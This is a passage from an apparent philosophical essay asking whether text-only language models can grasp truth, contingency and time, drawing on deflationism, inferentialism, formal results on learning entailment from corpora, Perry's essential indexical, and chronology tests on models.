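Deflationists deny that truth has a nature that a theory of worlds and times could describe. They hold that to say it is true that snow is white is just to say that snow is white, and that the schema "'p' is true if and only if p" is all there is to the notion. The word "true" is useful mainly because it lets people endorse claims without repeating them, as in Tarski's example about the first sentence Plato wrote. A person has the notion if she is ready to infer "'The bridge is open' is true" from "The bridge is open", and the reverse. The problem about grass does not arise here, because the same sentence appears on both sides of the biconditional.

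On this view, premise 1 sets too strict a requirement for having a notion of truth. But the same requirement may apply to understanding sentences, and the schema is only useful to someone who understands the sentence on its right-hand side. A deflationist can't simply say that understanding a sentence consists in knowing its truth condition, because she explains truth by means of sentences that people already understand. Davidson explained meaning by means of truth, so she has to explain meaning in some other way. Suppose that understanding "The bridge is open" requires being able to tell open bridges from closed ones. Then the circumstances in premise 1 would be needed for understanding the sentence. That would be nearly as damaging to a text-only model, because a system that understood no sentences about bridges would have no use for calling them true.

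Deflationists also cannot accept every instance of the schema. Pietroski imagines a box containing four slips of paper. Three read "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 2 = 5" and "3 + 3 = 7", and the fourth reads "Three of the sentences in the box are not true". If the fourth sentence were true, only two of the four would not be true, so it isn't true. Three of the sentences in the box are therefore not true, so the right-hand side of the schema holds for the fourth sentence while the left-hand side fails.

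If the fourth slip had read "4 + 4 = 9", a person could have made the same remark about the box and been right. Pietroski concludes that sentences of natural languages don't have truth conditions, though people use them to make true claims. A more modest conclusion could be that whether an instance of the schema is safe can depend on a contingent fact, such as what somebody wrote on a slip of paper. Someone has to know what is in the box to spot the problem, but doesn't obviously have to consider what else might have been in it.

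### Inferentialism and consensus

Inferentialists explain a sentence's meaning by its role in reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of this view to language models. Many of the inferences that matter to Brandom depend on the content of words rather than on logical form. For example, a speaker may infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" without adding a premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa think language models learn such inferences from patterns in their training text. On this account, "true" works rather like a pronoun. Someone who replies "That's true" picks up an earlier claim and commits herself to it.

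This account avoids possible worlds, but it still involves some modality. In one of Arai and Tsugawa's examples, a speaker cannot commit herself to both "This apple is green" and "This apple is red". Treating one claim as excluding the other is close to grasping that they cannot both hold. Time matters too, because a green apple may turn red by September, so the two claims conflict only if they concern the same time. An inferentialist may therefore need something like premise 1, though she will describe the grasp it requires as mastery of rules for making and withdrawing claims. Text contains many examples of people following those rules, which makes it harder to argue that a model couldn't learn them from text.

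Arai and Tsugawa reject truth-conditional semantics for language models partly because they find it counterintuitive that the models' output would be meaningless. This assumes that the output has meaning, which is one of the questions in dispute. They propose instead a consensus theory, on which truth arises in exchanges between models and people. They treat negative feedback from human raters in post-training as a sanction for breaking a norm, and count an answer as correct if it follows the norms that people and models share. Their theory therefore explains less about models trained only on text.

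The usual objection to consensus theories is that everyone can agree on something false. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured". They expect the model to come to believe the new sentence, and they use the case to show how loosely models are connected to the world. If the people who rate the model's answers had also read only the altered text, they would agree with the model, but the sentence would still be false. A coherence theory, on which claims are true if they fit into a large and consistent body of claims, has a similar difficulty. A careful novelist can write a consistent body of falsehoods, and two consistent bodies of claims can contradict each other.

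Critics complain that Brandom's theory "loses the world". He answers by separating what speakers take to be correct from what is correct. In later work he adds that the world has a conceptual structure independent of speakers. Arai and Tsugawa report both answers but agree with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in criticising the second. They also ground correctness in the preferences of human raters. That makes Brandom's distinction hard for them to keep, because if the raters' preferences settle what is correct, the raters cannot all be wrong.

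A notion of truth must allow for a claim to be false even though everyone accepts it. This does not require contingency, since a whole class can agree on the wrong answer to a sum that could not have come out any differently. When we say that apples could be different from what everyone supposes, "could" concerns what might turn out to be the case, for all anyone knows.

### A thinker who knows only arithmetic

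If someone could add, multiply and prove general results about numbers, but had no opinions about anything else, each of her sentences would be either necessarily true or necessarily false. None of them would be tensed, because arithmetical facts don't change over time.

Tarski's method defines truth for her language without mentioning worlds or times. "7 + 5 = 12" is true if and only if "7 + 5" and "12" stand for the same number. "Every number has a successor" is true if and only if "*x* has a successor" holds whatever number *x* stands for. The definition does involve variation, because "*x* is even" holds of 4 and not of 5, but this variation is between numbers, not between possible worlds or times.

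The arithmetician seems to have a notion of truth. She can write "7 + 5 = 13", check it and strike it out as false. She can wonder whether a general claim is true before she finds a proof. Her calculations take time, and she may change her mind during them, but the numbers don't change. If she does have a notion of truth, premise 1 is false when "circumstances" means worlds and times.

On Stalnaker's approach, all truths of arithmetic have the same content, so it is hard to say what the imagined thinker learns when she discovers a new one. Stalnaker suggested that a person who learns a mathematical truth learns a contingent fact about language, namely that a certain sentence expresses the necessary proposition. "7 + 5 = 12" might have meant something else, so learning this fact excludes some possibilities. But the imagined thinker knows nothing about language beyond how to use her notation,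 and her discovery seems to be about numbers. Some philosophers distinguish her beliefs by adding impossible worlds, including worlds where 7 + 5 is 13, but these worlds are not ways things could be.

The snow and grass problem also has an arithmetical version. Pietroski's example is that "3 = 2 + 1" is true if and only if 112 = 67 + 45. Both equations are necessarily true, so there is no possible situation in which one is true and the other false. Pietroski points out that Tarski had no reason to object to this result, because he was defining truth for invented languages, not explaining what anyone's words mean. Someone who does want to explain meaning will object that the biconditional is no use, because "3", "2" and "1" have nothing to do with 112. That objection is based on how the sentence is built from its parts and doesn't involve possibility.

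A defender of the argument can restrict premise 1 to sentences about changeable or contingent matters. The restricted premise is more plausible, but it yields the narrower conclusion that a text-only model might lack a notion of truth for sentences about bridges and still have one for sums. It is also doubtful that these would be two notions. If the arithmetician later learned about snow, she could apply the schema to "Snow is white" as she had to equations. She would need to learn what snow is, and perhaps how things change, but it is not clear that she would need a new idea of truth.

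### A thinker who believes everything is necessary

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Spinoza held that things could not have been produced in any other way. His claim is stronger than determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix later ones, because a determinist can allow that the world might have started differently. The engineers closed the bridge on Tuesday, and a follower of Spinoza who lives nearby would think the crew could not have come a day earlier, as they did in w2.

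Suppose a woman believes that nothing is contingent. On Monday evening she still doesn't know whether the bridge will be open in the morning, so she telephones the highway authority. If the bridge is closed on Tuesday and a neighbour tells her it is open, she will say that he told her something false. She clearly has a notion of truth, so having one does not require believing that anything is contingent.

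She still has the idea of contingency, just as an atheist has the idea of a god. She can describe what happens in w2 and explain why she thinks it impossible. Her case therefore refutes only the version of premise 1 that requires a belief in contingency. A counterexample to the version that requires the idea of contingency must be a thinker who lacks that idea, and the arithmetician is a better candidate.

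Both thinkers can treat a question as open. Before telephoning, Spinoza's follower cannot rule out either that the bridge will be open or that it will be closed. Before finishing a long multiplication, the arithmetician cannot rule out several answers, though only one of them is possible. Philosophers call these alternatives epistemic possibilities, things that may be so for all a person knows. Premise 1 would be more defensible if it said that a notion of truth requires a grasp of epistemic possibilities. Davidson later made a related claim about belief, which he thought required an idea of error. The revised premise requires less than the original argument, because a thinker can grasp epistemic possibilities without any view about how the world might have been.

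Spinoza's doctrine that only one world is possible is also a problem for identifying content with a set of possible worlds. If he was right, "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" have the same content on this view, because both are true in the one possible world. Davidson's test would lose its force as well, because there would be no possible case of black snow to consider. Lewis and Stalnaker would reply that Spinoza was wrong, but the two sentences would surely differ in meaning even if he was right, so it is hard to believe that the difference depends on what is really possible.

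### How far time and possibility are parallel

A point of evaluation pairs a world with a time, which suggests that the two play the same kind of role. In *Tenseless/Non-Modal Truthmakers for Tensed/Modal Truths*, Dyke (2007) distinguishes the parallel between time and possibility in language from the parallel between them in reality.

Sentences about time and possibility can be analyzed in closely parallel ways. One approach treats "it was the case that" and "it is possible that" as operators, expressions that attach to a sentence to form another, as tense logic does for the past and future. Another uses quantifiers, so that the bridge is open at some earlier time or in some possible world. On the second approach, "now" refers to the time of speaking, just as "actual" refers to the speaker's world.

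The parallel between times and worlds is more contentious in metaphysics. Presentists believe that only present things exist, and actualists believe that only actual things do. Eternalists hold that all times and their contents are equally real, and modal realists say the same about all possible worlds. Many philosophers accept the past as real but do not believe there is a real world where the crew came on Monday. Dyke reports that eternalists typically use the quantifier approach for both times and worlds but accept only the times as real. Following the philosopher Ned Markosian, she suggests that presentists think of time as basically like possibility, while eternalists think of it as basically like space.

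Dyke also warns against inferring the structure of reality from the structure of language. Even if nobody can translate "The enemy is now approaching" into a tenseless sentence with the same meaning, it doesn't follow that reality contains a special tensed fact. A particular utterance of the sentence may be true simply because the enemy's approach happens at the same time as the utterance. Dyke argues that one can similarly hold that non-modal facts make modal sentences true. If so, a semanticist who writes (w, t) has not shown that truth depends on modal facts, let alone that a thinker who can tell true from false must have the ideas of a world and a time.

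Davidson's theory illustrates how truth could require time but not possibility, since it relativises truth to times but not to worlds. It suits Spinoza's follower, for whom "The bridge is open" is true on Monday and false on Tuesday, and there is no other world to consider. The reverse is also possible. If people spoke only in dated sentences, such as "The bridge is open on 5 October 2026", the truth of their sentences could vary between worlds but not between days. They would have no use for tense, but they would need some grasp of time to understand the dates.

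People also encounter times and possibilities differently. A woman who crosses the bridge on Monday and finds it closed on Tuesday has seen one case in which a sentence is true and another in which the same sentence is false, and she can remember one while looking at the other. But nobody has observed the bridge in w2, which is an unrealised possibility. People learn about such possibilities by reasoning from what they have observed, by imagining, or from what others tell them, often in words.

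## Contingency: whether text shows which world is actual

On Tuesday, while the bridge is closed, four people write "The bridge is open". One owns a hotel on the far side and doesn't want to lose guests. One crossed on Monday and hasn't heard about the repairs. One is writing a chase scene for a novel, and one is describing another bridge a few miles upstream, which is open. All four identical sentences go into a training corpus.

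The surrounding text offers clues about whether a sentence describes the actual world. A cover may say "a novel", and a page that sells hotel rooms is an unreliable source on road closures. But these clues are also text, and no wording guarantees that a sentence describes the actual world, because anyone who wants to be believed can use it. A novelist can begin with "This is a true story", and a liar can say she saw the events herself.

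According to premise 3, text cannot supply a grasp of contingency, for example that the bridge is closed but could have been open. Finding out whether it is closed is a different task, and the traveller who has lost track of the days can't do it either. A corpus that mixes reports with errors, lies and fiction makes it harder to find out which world is actual, but it also describes many worlds where things are different. Three formal results help show how much a learner could get from such a corpus.

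### Sentences true by meaning and sentences true by fact

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if its meaning alone makes it true. According to *Language Models and Meaning*, "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is analytic and "A scalpel is sharp" is not, but a model can't tell them apart, because the first doesn't appear in the corpus as a definition. The essay compares the model to a person who learns an unknown language only by guessing the next word. She might become very good at it without knowing whether she was asking a question or making a statement, so she could hardly know which of her statements were definitions.

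A learner could still use denials to tell contingent sentences from analytic ones, since people do complain about blunt scalpels, but it would make mistakes. "Scalpels are smaller than houses" is contingent, because someone could build an enormous scalpel, yet hardly anybody has ever denied it, so a learner that took every undenied sentence to be analytic would misclassify it. Fiction would help, since a story about giants might contain a scalpel larger than a house, but some contingent truths are too uninteresting to have been varied even in fiction.

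It is unclear how much such mistakes matter. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no clear line separates analytic truths from the rest, and English speakers hesitate over cases such as "A scalpel has a blade". If competent speakers can't sort every sentence, a model's failure to do so doesn't show that it lacks the idea of contingency. A model has that idea if it treats many true sentences as ones that might have been false.

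### Learning from assertions

In 2021, Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value and always gets a correct answer. This is the best case for learning from text that tends to be true, in which people state identities they believe, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

Merrill and his co-authors' positive result concerns languages they call strongly transparent, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The learner can file each expression under the first string with the same value. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression itself. A match found once holds everywhere, because values never depend on context. A separate procedure that cannot ask any questions can then compare expressions from the learner's records alone, which they call emulation.

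The learner ends up with groups of equivalent expressions. In a language whose sentences are all true or false, the sentences form two groups, and nothing in the records shows which group is the true one. Strong transparency also leaves out contingency, so it suits "2 + 6 = 8" but not "The bridge is open".

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this on real networks. They invented a language of logical formulas and trained a next-word predictor with about 87 million parameters on equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). They then tested whether a probe could tell from the network's internal states if two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, against 50% for an untrained network. When the training text had no equations of the form a = a, accuracy stayed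 at about 50%. The result also depended on transparency: when they changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on its place in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%. A network that learned by filling in missing symbols did much worse with the same probe, even on the transparent language.

Every equation in the training text was correct. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn which sentences agree in truth value from a corpus with no errors, lies or fiction. It does not test whether a network can do so when the corpus includes text by people like the hotel owner and the novelist.

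### One author or many

In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues let the value of an expression vary between possible worlds. They first imagine a corpus by a single author who regards several worlds as possible and treats two sentences as equivalent only if they have the same truth value in all those worlds. This is a good test of whether two sentences have the same truth condition, so a learner that could use it could sort the sentences of a transparent language much as before.

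The paper's theorem for this case is slightly different and, as stated, false. It concerns whether each sentence is true in all the author's worlds. Suppose the author is unsure whether the bridge is open. Then neither "The bridge is open" nor "The bridge is closed" is true in all her worlds, so the two sentences match in this respect although they never have the same truth value. Comparing their truth values in each world avoids the problem.

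They then imagine a corpus by many authors, each of whom believes in just one world. Two sentences count as equivalent if at least one author gives them the same truth value. In this case, even a learner who can ask unlimited questions can't determine what the sentences mean. For example, suppose there are two authors, and both think that a bridge and a tunnel are closed. Both give "The bridge is open" and "The tunnel is open" the same truth value, so the sentences count as equivalent. If one author then decides that the tunnel is open, the sentences still count as equivalent because the other author hasn't changed his mind. The learner gets the same answer as before, even though one author now believes that the tunnel is open and neither believes that the bridge is.

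Merrill and his co-authors suggest that the case with many authors may be a natural model of training corpora, which combine inconsistent sources. But this model leaves out a lot of what a learner can see in a real corpus, including how often people write each sentence and which sentences the same author puts together.

### Text as a mixture of belief worlds

Both kinds of information play a part in a later result. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat each text as the work of a writer who believes that the world is a certain way. If w is that belief state, the probability of a text z in the corpus is

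p(z) = Σ_w p(w) × p(z | w),

where p(w) is the probability that a writer believes she is in w, and p(z | w) is the probability that such a writer produces z. A language model gets the texts but never w. In one of their examples the text is in the voice of the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók, whose world goes into the sum alongside that of someone reviewing a coffee maker. Errors fit into this picture easily, because the writers only have to say what they believe. One could fit in lies as well, as texts from a world that the liar pretends to believe in.

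Suppose 70% of writers believe that the bridge is open and 30% believe that it is closed. Each writes a text of two sentences, choosing at random from the sentences she believes, and she may repeat herself. A writer who thinks the bridge is open can choose between "The bridge is open" and "There is a bridge", while one who thinks it is closed can choose between "The bridge is closed" and "There is a bridge". The chance that a text has "The bridge is open" twice is 0.7 × ½ × ½, or 17.5%. The other combinations work out in the same way:

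| First sentence | then "The bridge is open" | then "The bridge is closed" | then "There is a bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is open" | 17.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| "The bridge is closed" | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| "There is a bridge" | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25% |

A learner with only these percentages can discover how the sentences are related. "Open" and "closed" never occur together, which suggests that they exclude each other. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that for writers of this kind, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

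p(xy) = p(xx),

that is, when a writer who has just written x is as likely to go on with y as to repeat x. "The bridge is open" passes the test with "There is a bridge", since both figures are 17.5%. The reverse fails, because 17.5% is less than 25%. The learner has found out that a bridge can exist without being open.

By the same test, every sentence in the table entails "There is a bridge", so the bridge's existence looks necessary. It is contingent, but every writer in the example believes the bridge exists. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen exclude such cases by assuming that p(w) is above zero for every possible world, so any way things could be has some chance of being what a writer believes. Real writers surely don't satisfy that assumption. But a single novelist who described the valley without a bridge would correct this mistake, so fiction can make contingency easier to learn even though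 it makes the actual world harder to identify.

Real people don't choose at random among the sentences they believe, and Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen go on to a more realistic speaker, whom they call Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice. Such speakers want to give the listener information while keeping the effort low:

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)).

Here I(z; w) measures how far the text moves the listener towards believing w, c(z) is the cost of producing it, and α says how much information matters relative to cost. They assume that a listener learns nothing from a sentence that already follows from earlier ones. The test then becomes

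p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. After y itself, adding y tells the listener nothing, so if the ratio is the same after x, then y adds nothing to x either.

The proof assumes a model that has learned all the probabilities exactly. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to compare four-word sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on, and about ten million times as much to compare ten-word sentences. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but people so rarely say the same thing twice in a row that training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate.

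### The entailment test on trained models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing or not, and computed

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

If the theory were right, this score would be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for the others. On four general collections of sentence pairs, the score separated the two groups better than chance, but entailed pairs scored higher, which is the reverse of the prediction. On these collections, models that were better at predicting text also separated the groups more clearly. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" followed the original prediction.

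To find out why, Merrill and his co-authors searched books, news, reviews and other web text for sentences that follow from the five sentences before them. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences did, depending on the source. They estimated that speakers who always avoid redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. About 44% of the cases they examined were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer described an oyster dinner in detail, then concluded that the oysters were fairly disappointing. Repetition didn't seem to explain the reversal. A better explanation may be that people often state a conclusion after the reasons for it, although systematic errors in the models' estimates could also be responsible.

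These results support the idea that text carries information about entailment, but they count against the account of speakers from which Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen derived the formula. A practical difficulty is that researchers needed human labels to find out which way the test works. According to an erratum to the 2022 paper, pairs that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test, so satisfying the formula is necessary for entailment but not sufficient.

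### "Every", "always" and "necessarily"

x entails y if y is true in every world where x is true. Asher and colleagues argue that language models cannot learn the "every" in this definition. This doesn't contradict the proof about ideal models, because that proof assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities, while Asher and colleagues ask what a model could learn from finite strings. They study this using the lists of coloured objects from which they build truth conditions.

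"Every object is blue" has to apply to lists of any length, including infinite ones. Asher and his co-authors say a model has learned this if, after a finite amount of training, it gives a list a probability above some fixed threshold exactly when all its objects are blue. A model trained on lists of up to n objects calculates the probability of a longer list by multiplying in more factors, none above 1. They assume that the product eventually drops below any threshold. At some length, the model will therefore exclude a list in which everything is blue.

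Asher and his co-authors also give a version of the proof that starts from the probabilities the model assigns before training. In this version, the model assigns every continuation the same probability, and the objects already observed provide no information about the rest. Ten further objects can be blue or not blue in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the continuation in which all ten are blue has probability 1/1,024. They extend the result to any expression that depends on infinitely many conditions, such as "necessarily", which covers all possible worlds, and "always", which covers all times. However many dry days a list contains, it could rain on the day after the last one.

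The threshold is a strange standard. A model that gives each successive "blue" a probability of 0.999 will assign only about 0.00005 to a list of 10,000 blue objects, but it would assign much less to a list with one red object. Comparing the two probabilities seems a better way to judge what the model has learned. The assumption about equal likelihood excludes any preference for simple patterns. Without such a preference, a child who has heard "every" a finite number of times couldn't learn the word either. Asher and his co-authors reply that their result exploits particular features of language models and so goes beyond the traditional problem of induction. But a short rule covers lists of every finite length: check each object and answer "no" if one isn't blue. The proof doesn't show that a network that favoured simple rules couldn't find this one.

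They also report small tests in which RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, identified the odd object out in only 4 of 53 lists of two to ten objects, and never in a list of five or more. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better in 2023, but their answers varied from day to day. The proof implies that each model has some maximum length but doesn't establish what it is, so a failure with five objects might have a different cause.

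Even if the proof succeeded, it would be a bigger problem for necessity than for contingency, because one world where the bridge is open and one where it is closed are enough to show that "The bridge is open" is contingent. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models use modal words such as "might" and "must" correctly.

### The same text with the bridge open or closed

In the 70/30 example, the learner can recover the proportions and the relations between the sentences, but it can't work out from the table whether the bridge is open. If the bridge is open, 30% of the writers are mistaken, and if it is closed, 70% are. The percentages are the same either way, and so are the best predictions of the next word.

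How likely the majority is to be right depends on how the writers came by their beliefs. Suppose 70 of 100 writers say the bridge is open, 30 say it is closed, and a reader starts with even odds. By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply those odds by the probability of getting these reports if the bridge is open, divided by their probability if it is closed.

| How the 100 writers formed their beliefs | Odds that the bridge is open |
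|---|---|
| They would believe the same things whether it was open or closed | 1 to 1 |
| Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others | about 11 million to 1 |
| Each is right 40% of the time, independently of the others | 1 to about 11 million |
| 70 copied one notice and 30 copied another that is equally reliable | 1 to 1 |

The reports are the same in every row. When each writer is right 60% of the time, each extra report of "open" multiplies the odds that the bridge is open by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so 40 extra reports multiply them by 1.5⁴⁰. The mixture of reports alone doesn't determine which row applies. Bouyamourn's proof holds the corpus fixed while the facts vary, which amounts to assuming the row in which the writers' beliefs have nothing to do with the bridge.

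### True reports and their common cause

When people believe that a bridge is closed, it is usually because the bridge is closed. A closure leaves traces in many texts whose authors have never met. For example, the ferry company apologises for the queues, a school reports that its buses were late, and an engineer mentions a cracked bearing. People who are mistaken or lying have no common event to draw on, so their stories tend to differ in detail. Perhaps a learner could use agreement between independent texts to find out which writers are reliable.

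In the mixture model, text could not show which world is actual, because Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen treat the texts as independent draws with fixed proportions of belief. One writer's report of a closure therefore doesn't make another writer's mention of a ferry queue more likely. In a real corpus, reports of the closure and the queue occur together, and a model that represents the closure can predict both.

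In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours truth when errors are random. He trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and all the wrong ones his program could have generated. A model that copied the frequencies in the text would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the truth on the same corpus.

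When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the preference disappeared in almost all of his tests. If solutions by the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. Krestnikov also altered half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing names, so that "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models didn't favour the original paragraphs. (Hilary Putnam's permutation argument raises a related worry about what words refer to.)

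So models slightly favor the truth over scattered errors, but they can be as likely to favor a consistent falsehood as the truth. The models tested were small, and the mathematical results may not apply to reports about bridges, since correct solutions agree because they follow the rules of arithmetic, while true reports agree because they describe what happened.

Consistent falsehoods are also common outside experiments. Thousands of writers agree that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, but the common cause of their agreement is a set of stories. A learner might notice that Holmes is missing from the census and police records, while real Londoners of the period appear in many kinds of documents. In general, descriptions of the actual world connect with far more of the corpus than any one fiction does. These connections are good evidence of which world is actual, but they would fail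 if somebody altered the whole corpus consistently, and they wouldn't help with a small event that only a few people recorded.

### Learning history from testimony

A student who reads about the Great Fire of London of 1666 is in a similar position, because everything she knows about it comes from what people wrote. She would believe the same things if someone had forged all the diaries, maps and parish records. Yet she still understands that the fire might never have happened. So if text-only models can't grasp such possibilities, the reason can't merely be that their evidence leaves open which world is actual.

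A defender of the argument can reply that the student, unlike a text-only model, has often compared what people say with what she sees. For example, her neighbour told her that the bridge was closed, and she walked down and found it closed. The philosopher David Hume thought that our trust in testimony rests on experience of this kind. On his view, the student's experience entitles her to extend that trust to testimony about the seventeenth century.

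Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, and that children do so before they have checked anything. He seems right about children, and even adults have checked only a tiny fraction of what they have accepted from others. But Reid's view may not help the model much. A student who is disposed to believe what people say starts with a presumption in favour of the actual world, which she can revise when reports conflict. Next-word prediction gives a model no such presumption, because it rewards the model equally for predicting a real diary and a forged one.

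The model might still learn from text how people decide which documents to trust. Historians write at length about comparing independent witnesses and spotting copies by the mistakes they share. A model that applied those methods could favour one row of the table over another for reasons much like the student's. It would still never have read a report and then looked at the bridge. That is a lack of grounding, and it gives no reason to think the model cannot represent the bridge as open in one world and closed in another.

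## Time: tense, "now" and facts that change

Someone can know that the repairs came after the last day of traffic, and that "The bridge is open" is true on Monday and false on Tuesday, without knowing whether today is Monday or Tuesday. A model might likewise learn from text the order in which things happened, and even which sentences are true at which dates, without learning today's date. Premise 3, that text cannot supply a grasp of time, therefore has to be tested separately for ordering events, handling truth values that change, and locating oneself in the present.

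### Prior's tenses and Kaplan's "now"

In the 1950s the logician Arthur Prior began to treat tenses as operators that shift the time at which one evaluates a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) lists four. P means "it has at some time been the case that" and F means "it will at some time be the case that". The stronger H means "it has always been the case that" and the stronger G means "it will always be the case that". On Tuesday in w1, "The bridge is open" is false, but P(the bridge is open) is true because the bridge was open on Monday. Operators can also combine. On Monday, FP(engineers close the bridge) is true, since by Wednesday the engineers will have closed it.

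The rules for the two weaker operators are short:

- Pφ is true at an instant t if and only if φ is true at some instant earlier than t.
- Fφ is true at t if and only if φ is true at some instant later than t.

The rules for evaluating sentences in Prior's language use only the order of the instants and a record of which simple sentences are true at each one. A system that had learned both could evaluate any sentence of the language at any instant it was given. But the rules don't mark any instant as the present, so a person could have the complete record and still not know which instant she was in.

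"Now" behaves differently from a tense. Suppose a passenger on Tuesday's ferry says, "Next week everyone now on this boat will be driving again." The future tense moves the evaluation to next week, but "now" still picks out the people on board on Tuesday. David Kaplan explained this by distinguishing an expression's character from its content. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises character as a function from contexts to contents. The character of "now" is the rule that it refers to the time of the context, and its content on a particular occasion is that time. "The bridge is open now" has the same character on both days of the bridge example, but its content is about the day on which someone says it.

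A model could plausibly learn the character of "now" from text, because newspapers and letters carry dates and the corpus contains "now" alongside thousands of different ones. It would also have to learn exceptions such as *On Monday the guard said, "The bridge is open now"*, where "now" refers to Monday because direct quotation shifts it to the guard's context. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) describes a similar mistake with "here", in which a model recommended Central Park and the Statue of Liberty to a speaker who had used the word in Los Angeles. Even a model that has learned the rule needs the context to find the content, and a corpus cannot contain the contexts in which people will later use the model.

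### Perry's professor

John Perry argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that no description can replace "now" in explaining certain actions. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting that he correctly believes starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain why he got up when he did, because he had held it all morning. A more detailed description, such as "when the church bell strikes twelve", explains this only if he also believes that the bell is striking now.

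Perry also rejects the solution that the professor believes a tensed proposition of Prior's kind, which is true at some times and false at others. The professor could have known all morning that "The meeting is starting" is true at noon and false at eleven, so he had the truth values right for every time. Perry concludes that we have to distinguish what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. In a later essay by Perry, a woman called Jane remarks that a committee meets at noon, then looks at her watch and hurries off, saying that it meets now. The two remarks seem to express the same proposition, but only the second explains why she hurried.

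Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued against this conclusion in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* takes up Perry's response to them. Cappelen and Dever think the puzzle isn't specific to words like "now". Lois Lane may run to meet Superman and ignore Clark Kent, though they are the same man, so different ways of thinking about one thing can affect action even when the words are ordinary names. If they are right, Perry's conclusion was too broad, but the professor will still miss his meeting unless something in him changes at noon.

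A model with fixed weights produces the same probabilities for the same input in 2024 and in 2026. Its computation varies with the text it is processing, so it can follow a story from morning to evening, but the passing of real time has no effect on it unless somebody puts that into the input. Perry imagines two lost campers with the same guidebook, who could mark all the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are. Likewise, someone reading a complete and accurate history of the world, with a date on every sentence, could not work out today's date from it.

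This lack is real, but training on text does not cause it. A network trained on years of video and then frozen would also have no access to the present. And not knowing the date does not show that a system has no notion of truth, any more than it shows this of the traveller who has lost track of the days.

### Aristotle and Galileo

The best-known example of a model's supposed failure to grasp time concerns the order of events. Ackermann and Emanuilov imagine telling a model that "Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo about celestial motion" and asking how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. They say a model may write a fluent essay about telescopes and Aristotle's cosmology, because both names often occur near words about astronomy and philosophy.

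The example is meant to show that chronology has no place in the structure of what a model learns, but it also tests obedience. The prompt includes a false premise and requests an explanation, and a model trained to be helpful may go along with any premise. A fair comparison would use people whose dates are compatible. Charles Darwin and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day in 1809, so one could ask how Lincoln's lessons about finches influenced Darwin. If a model accepted this premise as often as the original one, its trouble would be with false premises in general. Models do sometimes reject false premises. *HALoGEN* (2025) quotes a small Llama 3 model that was asked about Albert Einstein's "famous meeting" with one Paulo Schroeber and replied that there was no record of it.

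Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the same model often gives the correct dates when asked directly. This is weaker evidence that it grasps order than it may seem, because the model could have memorised "384 BC" with one name and "1564" with the other without ever comparing them. A better test is whether a model that has the dates can put them in order.

Newer models get this prompt wrong less often, as Ackermann and Emanuilov concede. The closest systematic test is in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* by Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025). They asked GPT-4.1 whether various American presidents could have done things such as fly in an aeroplane while in office. It was right in 91% to 99.8% of cases, depending on how they grouped the questions. They also asked whether groups of presidents had all been alive at the same time, with equal numbers of true and false cases.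 Accuracy was 93% to 95% for pairs and 85% to 88% for groups of four.

In one answer, GPT-4.1 first said that Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower couldn't have met, and only then compared their dates, noting that their lives had overlapped from 1890 to 1893. It ended by calling a meeting chronologically possible but implausible. These questions all draw attention to dates, though, and Ackermann and Emanuilov expect failures when a prompt doesn't. Testing their prediction would require putting false premises in requests about something else.

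### Putting known events in order

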